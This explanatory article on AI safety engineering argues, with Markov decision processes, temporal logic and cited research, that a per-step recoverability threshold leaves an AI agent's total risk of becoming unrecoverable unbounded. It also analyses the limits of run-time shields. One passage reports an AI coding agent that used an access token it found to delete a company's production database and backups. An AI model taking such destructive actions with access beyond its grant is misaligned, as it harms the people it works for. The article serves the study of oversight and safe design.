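# Why a recoverability threshold on each step does not bound the risk of losing recoverability over indefinite AI operation

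## What does it mean to require that an AI system stays recoverable?

An AI system is recoverable if, whatever has gone wrong so far, there is still a way to return it to normal operation under human direction. Hardly anyone can guarantee this for a system that acts in the world, so a natural safety requirement is that the chance of recovery be at least, say, 99.9% at every step. But the threshold applies to each step separately, and a system that runs indefinitely takes an unlimited number of steps. It can meet the threshold at every step until recovery becomes impossible, and still be almost certain to reach that point eventually. Whether this happens depends on exactly what the 99.9% is a probability of, which takes a few definitions to state.

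### A server with one backup

Suppose an AI agent administers a company's server, which holds a live database with a single backup. Four situations matter. In the *normal* situation, the database and backup are intact and the agent works under its operators' direction. In the *damaged* situation, the live database is corrupt but the backup is intact. In the *fragile* situation, the live database and part of the backup are corrupt. In the *lost* situation, both the database and the backup are gone.

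These situations are the states of a model. In each state the agent has some actions to choose from, and each action leads to a next state with known probabilities (the numbers here are only illustrative):

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| normal | serve requests | normal |
| normal | install an upgrade | normal 0.99, damaged 0.01 |
| damaged | wait | damaged |
| damaged | restore in place | normal 0.995, lost 0.005 |
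| damaged | restore in stages | normal 0.99, fragile 0.01 |
| fragile | rerun the restore | normal 0.8, lost 0.2 |
| fragile | salvage | normal 0.45, fragile 0.5, lost 0.05 |
| lost | anything | lost |

A model of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may use the whole history. Once a policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. An agent that upgrades whenever it can, restores in stages and salvages when it has to gives one chain, while an agent that waits in *damaged* gives another, in which the first corruption permanently ends normal operation. The chance of reaching a target can vary widely between policies. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of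 Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which that chance, from the same state, is 0.5 under the worst policy and 1 under the best.

### Home and lost

The home set consists of the states that count as recovered. On the server, the only such state is *normal*. A lost state is one from which no available policy can reach the home set. Once the system enters a lost state, every later state is also lost, because if an action had any positive probability of leading to a state from which the home set was reachable, the home set would have been reachable from the earlier state too.

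Whether a state counts as recoverable depends on how the home set is defined. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' tool calls by how far they can be reversed, and sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state exists, the actor can write that state back without anyone else's intervention, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. If "home" means that the database looks as it did before the agent touched it, a restore can reach home and still delete a row that a colleague added in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi observed this when they undid the creation of a database table by dropping it. If "home" includes the condition that no outsider has read the customer records, one leaked file makes home unreachable, even with a backup.

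The word "available" matters just as much. In April 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call the programming interface of the hosting company, Railway. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the interface ran deletions immediately "with no way to undo it". Railway at first seemed unable to recover either the database or the backups, but later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

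PocketOS was in a lost state if the model contains only the agent and the customer's own tools, but not if it also contains Railway's staff and whatever they could still retrieve. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions through that interface, which adds a state to the model between the mistake and the loss.

### Recovery value

The recovery value V(s) of a state s is the highest probability, over all available policies, of ever reaching the home set from s. It satisfies a Bellman equation, an equation that ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can come next:

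- V(s) = 1 if s is in the home set;
- V(s) = 0 if s is lost;
- otherwise V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The value of an action is the average value of the states it may lead to, and the value of a state is the value of its best action.

In the server's *fragile* state, rerunning the restore has a value of 0.8. Salvaging leaves the agent in *fragile* half the time, so the value x of salvaging until the state changes satisfies x = 0.45 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.9. Salvaging is better, so V(fragile) = 0.9. In *damaged*, restoring in place has a value of 0.995, while restoring in stages has a value of 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999. The recovery values of *normal*, *damaged*, *fragile* and *lost* are therefore 1, 0.999, 0.9 and 0.

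There is a catch, and it comes from the option to wait. Waiting in *damaged* leads back to *damaged*, so the equation there really reads V = max(0.995, 0.999, V). The value 0.999 solves it, but so does 1. The second solution would credit the agent with a recovery that it puts off forever. Pranger (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a university lecture, accordingly adds the condition that the solution be the smallest one. A standard way to find it is value iteration: start with 1 on the home set and 0 everywhere else, then apply the equation again and again. After n rounds the number at each state is the best chance of getting home within n steps. For *damaged* the rounds give 0.995, 0.998, 0.9985, 0.99875 and so on up towards 0.999. (With only one step to spare, restoring in place is the better choice. With two or more, restoring in stages wins.)

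Programs usually stop when two successive rounds hardly differ, but Kohlen and colleagues point out that the answer at that point can still be arbitrarily wrong. To fix this, they also compute an upper estimate that starts at 1 and moves down toward the true value. They first remove loops such as the waiting option, because the upper estimate would otherwise get stuck on them.

The best policy for reaching a recovery target doesn't need memory or randomness. Pranger notes that one fixed action per state is enough, so a rescue plan for the server fits in a short table: in *damaged*, restore in stages; in *fragile*, salvage.

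### Hazard and lifetime risk

Recovery value measures what the best policy could achieve from the current point. Two more quantities describe what the agent actually does. The hazard at a given step is the probability that the system becomes lost at that step, given the history and that it is not already lost. The lifetime risk is the probability that the system ever becomes lost.

Suppose an agent starts in *damaged*, restores in stages and salvages if necessary. Its hazard is 0 in *damaged*, because nothing it does there leads directly to *lost*, and 0.05 at each step in *fragile*. If it only serves requests after getting home, its lifetime risk is 0.001, which is exactly one minus the recovery value of its starting state.

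Suppose a second agent does all the same things, except that it goes back to installing upgrades once it is home. It will sometimes land in *damaged* again, and each new excursion (a stretch of operation that leaves the home set and ends in return or loss) adds to its lifetime risk. Yet *damaged* has a recovery value of 0.999 for both agents. *Normal* has a recovery value of 1 for both, because a system in that state is already home, regardless of what the agent does next.

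### Writing the requirement down

Engineers who check such models by computer usually write their requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. The one that matters here is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. Its basic ingredients are labels on states, such as "home" and "lost", which "and", "or" and "not" (¬) can combine. Two operators then describe a whole run of the system:

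- F home ("eventually home") is true of a run that reaches a home state at some point;
- G ¬lost ("always not lost") is true of a run in which no state is ever lost.

The operator P≥q turns a statement about runs into a statement about a state. P≥q(φ) holds at a state when a run starting there satisfies φ with probability at least q. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the full grammar, which also has operators for "next" and "until".

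P≥0.999(F home) means "from here, with probability at least 99.9%, the system eventually returns home". P≥0.999(G ¬lost) means "from here, with probability at least 99.9%, the system never becomes lost". The G formula therefore caps the lifetime risk of becoming lost at 0.001, whereas the F formula concerns a single return. In *damaged*, both formulas hold for the agent that gives up upgrading, but only the F formula holds for the agent that carries on.

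A PCTL formula of this kind is true or false of a Markov chain, so the agent's policy must be fixed before the formula can be evaluated. If the agent waits forever in *damaged*, P≥0.999(F home) is false there, although the recovery value is still 0.999. A requirement on recovery value concerns whether some policy could reach home, even if the agent's own policy never will. Ohlmann and colleagues mention that conventions differ on how policies are chosen. Those who construct a policy from a formula use one policy for the whole formula, while those who check a given model often allow a separate one for each P operator. The choice matters when one P operator is nested inside another.

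### Where such requirements come from

Much of the interest in requirements of this form comes from research on guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone cannot give high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, and proposes three components instead. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable; formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. A verifier computes or bounds that number. In the server example, the table of probabilities is the world model, P≥0.999(G ¬lost) could be the specification, and a sound version of value iteration could be the verifier.

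Dalrymple and colleagues suggest PCTL as one specification language and inequalities on the probability of reaching certain states as another. Because operators cannot always just switch a system off, as with the controller of a moving car, they want a trustworthy backup system that can take over and bring the whole system to a safe state. The safe states are a home set, and the backup system follows a policy for returning to it. They also distinguish deployment over an infinite time horizon from deployment for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. This distinction matters because they calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof covering n steps is only guaranteed to hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

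A threshold on each action is attractive because a running system can apply it on the spot. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that rejects any candidate action whose probability of harm is too high. The true probability is unknown, so they look for an upper bound on it. They consider several theories of the world, one of which is correct, without knowing which. If the theories are equally credible, the most pessimistic forecast among them is safe to use as the bound. Otherwise, the calculation has to include the evidence for each theory.

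The effect of such a guardrail depends on how its designers define harm. Suppose that on the server harm means being lost after the next step, and that the limit is 0.001. The guardrail then blocks restoring in place, which has a next-step risk of 0.005, and allows restoring in stages, which has a next-step risk of 0 but a risk of 0.001 at a later step. If the agent reaches *fragile*, the guardrail blocks every action. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm open, so a designer could instead use a longer-run risk, such as one minus the recovery value.

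### Why "at least q" and not certainty

Requiring almost-sure return (return with probability 1) would be simpler, but Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call it "too restrictive for most environments". They studied robots that learn by trial and error, and there is nearly always some small chance that an unlucky sequence of events breaks the machine. Most algorithms for such learning assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is final, but a toy helicopter that has crashed is a counterexample.

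The server example shows how restrictive it is to require certainty. No policy returns home from *damaged* with probability 1, and any upgrade can lead to *damaged*, so the agent is only ever allowed to serve requests. Lowering the required probability, q, from 1 to 0.999 makes upgrades possible again, but the operators must accept a risk of up to 1 − q.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore settled for a minimum probability of return, δ. A policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the system at time T, a return policy brings it back to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for failures both before the recall and on the way back. For the helicopter, this means landing safely with probability at least δ when the operator ends the experiment. The system is recalled only once, at a time that is either set in advance or random, and the experiment is finite in both cases.

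They also show why a list of safe states and actions can't give the same protection. In a small example, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at level 0.8 while the other ends in an inescapable state with probability 1. The policies differ in what they go on to do and how often, so the shared action is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. The same is true of installing an upgrade on the server.

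## Why does a threshold on every step not limit the total risk?

The problem is easy to see in a simplified version of the server with only two actions. At home, the system can *wait*, which always leaves it at home, or *work*, which leaves it lost with probability λ and at home otherwise.

### Wait or work

Before each action the system is at home, so its recovery value is 1. Working has a recovery value of (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × 0 = 1 − λ. If the per-step threshold requires every action to keep at least a 1 − λ chance of getting home, "work" passes every time, because the calculation does not depend on how many times the system has worked before.

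The system survives n uses of "work" only if every one of them goes well, which has probability (1 − λ)ⁿ. The chance that it is lost by then is therefore 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.001 this gives:

| Uses of "work" | Chance of being lost by then |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

If the risk of loss per use, λ, is one in a thousand, an agent that works once a minute reaches a 50% chance of loss in under twelve hours and a 99% chance in a little over three days. This limit looks harmless at first because the total risk after the first few uses is close to n × λ, where n is the number of uses. A stricter limit only postpones the loss. If λ is one in a million, the chance of loss reaches 50% after about 693,000 uses, which takes eight days for an agent that works once a second.

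The recovery value of a surviving system does not reflect this accumulated risk. If 1,000 copies of the system start out working, about 500 of them are lost after 693 uses. Each of the others is at home with a recovery value of 1, and its operators see nothing wrong. The average recovery value over all the copies has fallen to 0.5, but checking a surviving copy does not reveal that average. The threshold applies only to the next action of a system that has survived so far, and the recovery value returns to 1 after each use the system survives.

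### Counting excursions instead of actions

On the full server, an upgrade never destroys the data directly, but it sometimes starts an excursion. If each excursion returns with probability q, the probability that all n return is qⁿ, regardless of how many steps each one takes.

For the agent that restores in stages and salvages when it has to, q is 0.999, so it has an even chance of being lost after 693 excursions. One upgrade in a hundred starts an excursion, so that is roughly 69,000 upgrades. (The threshold of 0.999 has to apply at the start of each excursion for this agent to meet it. In *fragile*, halfway through a bad one, the recovery value is only 0.9.)

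Excursions won't all be equally dangerous, but suppose each one returns with probability at least q, whatever happened before it. The chance that n of them all return is then at least qⁿ. For any fixed q below 1, this lower bound approaches zero as n grows, so the threshold doesn't guarantee any positive chance of avoiding loss over unlimited operation. Loss is certain only under further conditions, such as an agent repeatedly taking the same risk.

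### What a shield with an absolute threshold guarantees

Engineers often enforce a per-step threshold with a shield, a run-time filter that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those that fail a safety condition. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, proved a bound on the total risk under such a filter. Their shield gives each action a in each state s a risk score σ(s, a), the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state within n steps after the action if the agent then follows the safest available policy. Unsafe states correspond to lost states here. With an absolute threshold, the shield permits the action if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, regardless of the other available actions.

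The theorem holds for any agent that picks only permitted actions. Such an agent reaches an unsafe state within n′ steps with probability at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n′.

This is the formula for "work" again. With λ = 0.001, the shield guarantees that the risk over 1,000 steps is no more than 63%. In their own experiments, which simulate an aircraft taxiing by camera, Scarbro and colleagues use limits of 0.1 to 0.3 and runs of up to 30 steps. Even at 0.1, the formula gives 96% after 30 steps. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover those experiments, because it assumes that the agent knows exactly which state it is in, and the camera software sometimes misjudges the aircraft's position.)

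The theorem also needs two assumptions. The starting state must have at least one permitted action, and the agent must never get stuck in a state that isn't unsafe but where the shield blocks every action. The server with a limit of 0.001 breaks the second assumption, because every action in *fragile* carries more risk than that. The chance of getting stuck has no general limit, since Scarbro and colleagues construct a system in which a permitted action leads to a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to 1. A longer lookahead or a different λ would fix the problem in that system. They suggest that, in practice, a stuck system could abort or hand over to manual control.

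Let gᵢ be the probability that, after i steps, the system is in a state with at least one permitted action. The first assumption gives g₀ = 1. A permitted action leads directly to an unsafe state with probability at most λ, because its score counts that outcome. By the second assumption, every other state it can lead to also has a permitted action. So gᵢ₊₁ ≥ (1 − λ) × gᵢ, and after n′ steps the system is still safe with probability at least (1 − λ)^n′.

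The bound does not depend on the lookahead n. Scarbro and colleagues show that, surprisingly, looking further ahead does not in general make a shield protect better. Their example has the same structure as "work", in which an action leads to an unsafe state with probability λ and otherwise returns the system to the state it was in. The risk score of "work" assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards, which is to wait forever, so "work" scores exactly λ however far the shield looks ahead. At the next step the agent works again, and the score is still λ because it again assumes that the agent will wait from then on.

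The lookahead would matter if the system could not wait. A five-step lookahead would then count six uses of "work" in a row and give it a score of nearly 6λ, so the shield would block "work" and leave the system stuck. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that a longer lookahead can also make a particular system safer in ways the theorem does not cover.

### Thresholds relative to the best available action

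Many shields don't use an absolute threshold, mainly because of stuck states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that instead compares each action with the safest one available. The shield has a strictness setting between 0 and 1, and it permits an action if its risk, multiplied by the setting, is no greater than the lowest risk available in that state. At a setting of 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a permitted action.

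With a relative threshold, even the local risk has no fixed limit. If the safest action in some state leads to harm with probability 0.9, the shield permits it, and perhaps worse actions too. Scarbro and colleagues say this is why relative thresholds give no global guarantee, because there is no fixed λ to put into the formula. Jansen and colleagues warn that their risk figures assume optimal choices later, and that a series of bad but permitted choices can lead to harm with high probability.

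Jansen and colleagues tested such a shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player has to collect every dot in a maze without being caught by a ghost. The shield looked ten steps ahead. Over an unlimited horizon, they note, the chance of a violation is often 1. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts it stayed at zero, because ten steps of warning were not enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

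The result also depends on what the shield compares. In the wait-or-work system, this shield would block "work" at every setting above 0, because waiting has zero risk and no multiple of zero reaches λ. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Their test problems all had some policy with no risk, and the shield permitted no risky choices.

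A relative shield can compare the chances of staying safe instead of the risks. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), uses this type of shield and contrasts it with an absolute one. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the best action in some state avoids harm with probability 0.75. An absolute shield permits actions that avoid harm with probability at least 0.6, while a relative shield lowers that minimum to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

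The thesis also gives an example in which the total risk can come arbitrarily close to 1, however strict the relative threshold is. It resembles wait-or-work, except that the safe option also carries a small risk. With illustrative numbers, the agent can *work*, which leads to harm with probability 0.01 and otherwise back to the same choice, or *retire*, which leads to harm with probability 0.01 and otherwise makes the system safe for good. Retiring at once avoids harm with probability 0.99, the best achievable. Working once and then retiring avoids harm with probability 0.99 × 0.99, which is 0.99 times the best achievable, so a threshold of 0.99 permits both actions. Jansen and colleagues' shield would also permit both at a setting of 0.5, because working once and then retiring is just under twice as risky as retiring at once.

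What happens then depends on how often the agent chooses to work:

| Chance of choosing "work" each time | Total risk of harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

All five agents satisfy the same threshold at every step.

A shield that uses only the current state can't distinguish these agents, because it has no record of the risks already taken. Heck and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses twice between a harmless action and one with a 0.1 risk, then faces a further 0.1 risk that it can't avoid. Including the unavoidable risk, the total is 0.19 if the agent takes one risky action and 0.271 if it takes two. If the overall limit is 0.2, the agent can take the risky action at the second choice only if it declined it at the first, so the shield would need a record of the first choice.

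### Return probability with a moving start

The requirement of a minimum chance of return goes back to Moldovan and Abbeel. Their definition accounts for accumulated risk, but the algorithm that applies the definition resets that accounting.

As a formula, a policy is δ-safe if there is some return policy for which

E[probability of reaching s₀ from S_T] ≥ δ.

Here s₀ is the home state, and S_T is the agent's state when it is recalled at time T. The average E includes runs in which the agent is already lost by then, and it also accounts for the agent's uncertainty about how its surroundings work. For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the recall has the same small probability, 1 − γ, of coming at every step.

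Suppose an agent always works, with λ = 0.001 and a recall after about 1,000 steps on average (γ = 0.999). The probability that it is at home when recalled is (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − λ)), which is 0.50. The policy is therefore only 0.5-safe, although each use of "work" succeeds with probability 0.999. The failing policy in Moldovan and Abbeel's small example also fails because of repetition, since it takes the same action forever. Safety therefore depends on how many times an agent visits a state, as well as on which states it visits.

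However, an exploring robot learns something at every step, so a plan made at the start soon goes out of date. After each step, their algorithm updates the robot's beliefs and solves the whole problem again. It takes the robot's current state as the new s₀, finds the best return policy, finds the best exploration policy that satisfies the constraint at level δ, and carries out that exploration policy's first action.

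This changes the guarantee in two ways. First, the calculation no longer includes the risk that the robot has already survived, and the new plan may run a fresh risk of up to 1 − δ. Second, the robot now has to be able to return to its current position, which may no longer be connected to the place where it began. For example, if a rover has rolled down a slope too steep to climb, the next plan only has to preserve its ability to return to the bottom of the slope.

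Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps, using safety levels that included δ = 0.98. If each round of planning incurred its full permitted risk of 2% on the next step, the chance of remaining recoverable through all 15,000 steps would be 0.98¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³², so the threshold provides no useful guarantee for the whole run.

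### Permitted risk is not actual risk

The simulated rover did far better than that. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much each run reduced the uncertainty (the entropy) of the rover's height map:

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| 0 (no safety constraint) | 3,214 |

The rover without a constraint soon got stuck in a crater. The one at 0.98 learned more than twice as much, and the one at 0.70, which was allowed a 30% risk in every round of planning, learned eleven times as much. One reported result per level is too little to estimate how often a rover would get stuck, but these rovers clearly weren't running the full 2% or 30% risk at every step.

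One likely reason is that the danger on Mars came mostly from not knowing the terrain. In the model, the rover can handle slopes between 45 degrees down and 5 degrees up, but it doesn't know the exact height of the ground. Once it has measured a slope, little uncertainty remains, and it can cross the same ground again at little risk. "Work" is different because its outcome is drawn at random each time.

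The method is also more cautious than its threshold suggests. Enforcing the exact constraint is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm enforces a stricter one that it can compute. In one small test world, a move had a 0.2 chance of making return impossible, but the algorithm treated the chance as 0.4. When the best plan allows several actions, the algorithm also chooses the safest.

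The threshold in the wait-or-work system also permits agents with very different lifetime risks. An agent that works ten times and then only waits has a lifetime risk of 1%, and one that never works has none, but the same threshold also lets an agent work until it is lost. The bound in Scarbro and colleagues' theorem applies to the riskiest agent that the shield permits. A given agent may be much safer, but its operators can't learn that from the threshold.

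Heck and colleagues measured how widely the results can vary. They tested a relative shield, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk available, with several agents and several limits on the overall risk. One agent managed a device's power supply and tried to serve as many requests as possible, ignoring safety. With an overall limit of 0.01, its risk under the shield was 0.479, almost fifty times the limit. This was the same as its risk without a shield, because the shield never blocked anything. A delivery drone that also ignored safety had a risk of 0.240 without a shield. Under the same kind of shield and the same limit, its risk fell to 0.001, a tenth of the limit.

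## Which ways of writing the requirement do limit the total risk?

"Always recoverable with probability at least 99%" can mean at least five different things, depending on when someone calculates the probability, which policy the calculation assumes, and whether it includes runs in which the system is already unrecoverable. Two put no limit on lifetime risk, two limit it to a chosen level, and one forbids any risk despite the 99%.

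The wait-or-work system, in which each use of "work" carries a risk λ of losing recoverability, is enough to distinguish most ways of writing the requirement. Below, λ is 0.001 and q is 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

### Thresholds on states and on actions

The weakest version requires every state that is not yet lost to have a recovery value of at least q. In wait-or-work the only such state is home, and its recovery value is 1, so the requirement holds even for q = 1. It would still hold if working destroyed the system half the time, because the recovery value of home doesn't depend on λ.

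This version depends on the agent only through the states it can visit, so a careful agent and a reckless one that can visit the same states either both meet the requirement or both fail it. In any model with finitely many states, some q above 0 works, because every state that isn't lost has a positive recovery value by definition, and q can be the smallest of these values. On the server with one backup, that value is 0.9, the recovery value of the *fragile* state.

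A threshold on actions is stricter. It requires the expected recovery value to be at least q after every permitted action. This is the per-step threshold, and "work" passes it every time as long as λ is at most 1 − q.

Pranger gives an example of a shield that uses such a threshold. A robot moves on a grid with a row of lava, and it sometimes slips. The shield blocks any action with more than a 0.05 risk of touching lava within two steps, assuming the robot moves as safely as it can afterwards. In the row beside the lava, the shield permits only the move away from it, which has a risk of 0.0318. From the next row, it permits the move back towards the lava, which has a risk of 0.0273. The shield therefore never blocks a robot that paces between these two rows. The listed risks imply that each visit to the row beside the lava has about a 3% chance of ending in the lava, so after about 22 visits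 the robot has a 50% chance of having touched it.

This weakness arises largely because the threshold on states applies only to those "not yet lost". A lost state has a recovery value of 0, so if the threshold covered lost states too, any agent that could ever reach one would fail. A check that runs alongside the system tends to leave lost states out without anyone deciding to, because nothing is left to protect after a loss.

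### A forecast made once, at the start

Suppose instead that the operators make a forecast before the first step and never replace it. Let S_t be the state of the system at step t. The requirement is

E[V(S_t)] ≥ q for every t,

where the average E covers all possible runs, including those in which the system is lost by step t. This does limit lifetime risk, to 1 − q. The proof takes three steps:

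1. V(S_t) is 0 if the system is lost at step t, and at most 1 otherwise. So E[V(S_t)] is at most the probability that the system is not lost at step t.
2. The probability of being lost at step t is therefore at most 1 − q, for every t.
3. Loss is permanent, so a system is lost at step t exactly when it became lost at some step up to t. As t grows, the probability of this rises towards the lifetime risk. It never exceeds 1 − q, so the lifetime risk doesn't either.

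The third step would fail if a system could regain recoverability after losing it. The chance that a system is unrecoverable on any given day could then stay at 1% while almost every run was unrecoverable on at least one day.

In wait-or-work, the recovery value is 1 for a surviving system and 0 for a lost one, so the forecast for an agent that always works is its chance of survival, 0.999^t. This falls from 0.99004 at step 10 to 0.98905 at step 11, which violates the requirement. An agent may work ten times if it then waits forever.

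The limit is higher for the server. With the agent that restores in stages and salvages when it has to, each upgrade has a one in 100,000 risk (0.01 × 0.001), so the forecast stays at 0.99 or above for up to 1,005 upgrades.

The forecast can never rise from one step to the next. The recovery value of a state is the value of its best action, so no action leads to a higher value on average than that of the state it starts from. At home the value is already 1. A minimum set on the forecast for one date therefore holds for every earlier date too, but not necessarily for later ones. Moldovan and Abbeel's minimum chance of return is a requirement of this kind for a single recall time. If that time is fixed in advance, the requirement limits the risk up to the recall but not afterwards.

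The forecast must not be renewed, because a new one after every step would leave out the risks the agent has already survived, as the replanning in Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm does. A surviving agent could then plan ten more uses of "work" at every step, carry out only the first, and never stop.

Judging everything from the start also has a drawback, because the requirement then limits only an average over runs. Suppose an agent makes one random choice before it begins, to work forever with probability 0.01 and otherwise to wait forever. Its forecast never falls below 0.99, so it passes. But if the operators then see it working again and again, the system is certain to lose recoverability, and the requirement still gives them no reason to step in.

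### When the chance of return must never fall below q

PCTL can express a demand that applies throughout a run, by placing one probability operator inside another:

P≥1(G P≥q(F home)).

The inner condition is that the agent has at least a probability q of getting home if it keeps following its fixed policy. The rest of the formula requires this condition to hold at every step of the run, with probability 1.

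Even with q = 0.99, the formula allows no risk of getting lost. The probability of return from a lost state is 0, so reaching one breaks the inner condition. Any chance of getting lost therefore puts the outer probability below 1. A single use of "work" in wait-or-work violates the formula, as does a single upgrade on the server.

The formula also implies that return must be certain from every state the system can reach, whether q is 0.99 or one in a million.

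To see why, suppose first that the Markov chain has finitely many states. A bottom strongly connected component is a set of states that the system cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. A lost state that only leads back to itself is one example. *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) states the fact that the proof needs: a finite chain enters some such component with probability 1, and then visits each of its states infinitely often. The argument runs as follows:

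1. If the formula holds, the probability of return is at least q, and so above 0, in every state that the system can reach.
2. This includes the states of every component that it can reach. The system cannot leave a component once inside, so each of them must contain a home state.
3. The system enters one of these components with probability 1 and then visits its home state infinitely often.
4. The same is true from any state that the system can reach. Return is therefore certain from all of them, and the formula holds with q = 1.

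Katoen (2018) proves a closely related result in the lecture course *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. For finite chains, the formula with q = 1 holds exactly when the system visits the home set infinitely often with probability 1. Engineers can state this property more directly as P≥1(G F home), according to *The P operator*, part of the documentation for PRISM, a program that checks such models. This version has no q that could mislead a reader.

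### The same result for agents with unlimited memory

An agent may base its choices on its whole history, for example by working less often the more it has worked before. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston et al., 2022) handles such agents by treating each possible history as a separate state. The resulting chain is infinite even if the MDP is finite, so the argument about components no longer applies.

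In an infinite chain, the system may never return even if return is possible from every state. Katoen describes a chain of numbered states in which the system moves one place further from state 0 with probability p and one place back otherwise. If p is 3/4, the chance of ever returning from state n is (1/3)ⁿ, which is always positive but approaches 0 as n grows.

A fixed q rules out that kind of drift. *Decisive Markov Chains* (Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr, 2007) considers chains in which the probability of reaching a target from each state is either 0 or at least some fixed α > 0. It shows that, with probability 1, such a chain either reaches a state from which the target is unreachable or visits the target infinitely often. The nested formula excludes the first case, so the system keeps returning to the target with probability 1.

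If the system is away from home and its chance of ever returning is at least q, then it has at least a q/2 chance of returning within some finite number of steps. If it isn't back by then, its chance of ever returning is still at least q, so the same argument applies again. The probability that it fails to return k times in a row is at most (1 − q/2)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows.

Lévy's zero–one law, a standard theorem of probability, gives the result for any random process, Markov or not. For any event determined by the whole run, the probability of the event given the history so far converges as the run continues. With probability 1, the limit is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

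Let E be the event that the system is at home at step m or later. From step m onwards, the nested formula keeps the probability of E at q or above. If E were not going to happen, this probability would converge to 0, which it can't do if it never falls below q. E therefore happens with probability 1. This is true for every m, so the system comes home infinitely often.

### What a deadline changes

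The threshold still matters if the formula sets a deadline for each return. Bordais and colleagues give the example of a system that must always have at least a 0.95 chance of reaching a good state within five steps. This formula also forbids every reachable lost state, but the 0.95 does not reduce to 1, because the system may miss the deadline 5% of the time. If it does, the same condition applies to the next five steps. The chance that it has still not returned is therefore at most 0.25% after ten steps and 0.0125% after fifteen. The system eventually returns with probability 1, and the threshold controls how quickly.

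### No room for errors in the model

A formula that permits no loss also requires the model to be exact. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, show this with a process that, from some starting states, is certain to stay inside a given set forever. They then give the process a small probability δ, at each step, of making a random jump that may land outside the set. The probability of staying inside forever drops from 1 to 0, however small δ is.

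An agent that always waits satisfies the nested formula in the wait-or-work model. But if each wait carries a one-in-a-billion risk that the model omits, the agent is certain to be lost eventually. The opening forecast and every other limit on risk over unlimited time have the same weakness.

### Allowing a small share of runs to fail

The formula becomes more useful if the outer probability is also less than 1:

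P≥p(G P≥q(F home)).

Again, the agent's policy is fixed. A run that loses recoverability breaks the inner condition, and the requirement allows at most a fraction 1 − p of runs to break it. The lifetime risk is therefore at most 1 − p, whatever q is.

In wait-or-work, the probability of return is always 1 or 0, so every q above 0 gives the same result. Always working fails the requirement for any p above 0, because it ends in loss with probability 1. With p = 0.99, the agent may work ten times and must then stop, as with the opening forecast.

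The outer threshold also limits the chance that the agent waits forever in *damaged*. Lifetime risk doesn't count this as a failure because the agent is never lost, but it breaks the inner condition because the agent never returns to normal operation. By Lévy's law, almost every run that keeps meeting the inner condition returns to normal operation infinitely often. So with probability at least p, the system avoids loss and keeps returning to normal operation.

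The role of q shows up on the full server, which has states between home and loss. Suppose an agent makes a fixed number of upgrades and then only serves requests. It restores in stages and salvages if necessary, so its probability of return is 0.999 in *damaged* and 0.9 in *fragile*. With p = 0.99, the formula allows the following:

| q | A run fails when it reaches | Chance of this per upgrade | Upgrades allowed | Lifetime risk |
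|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | *lost* | 1 in 100,000 | 1,005 | 1% |
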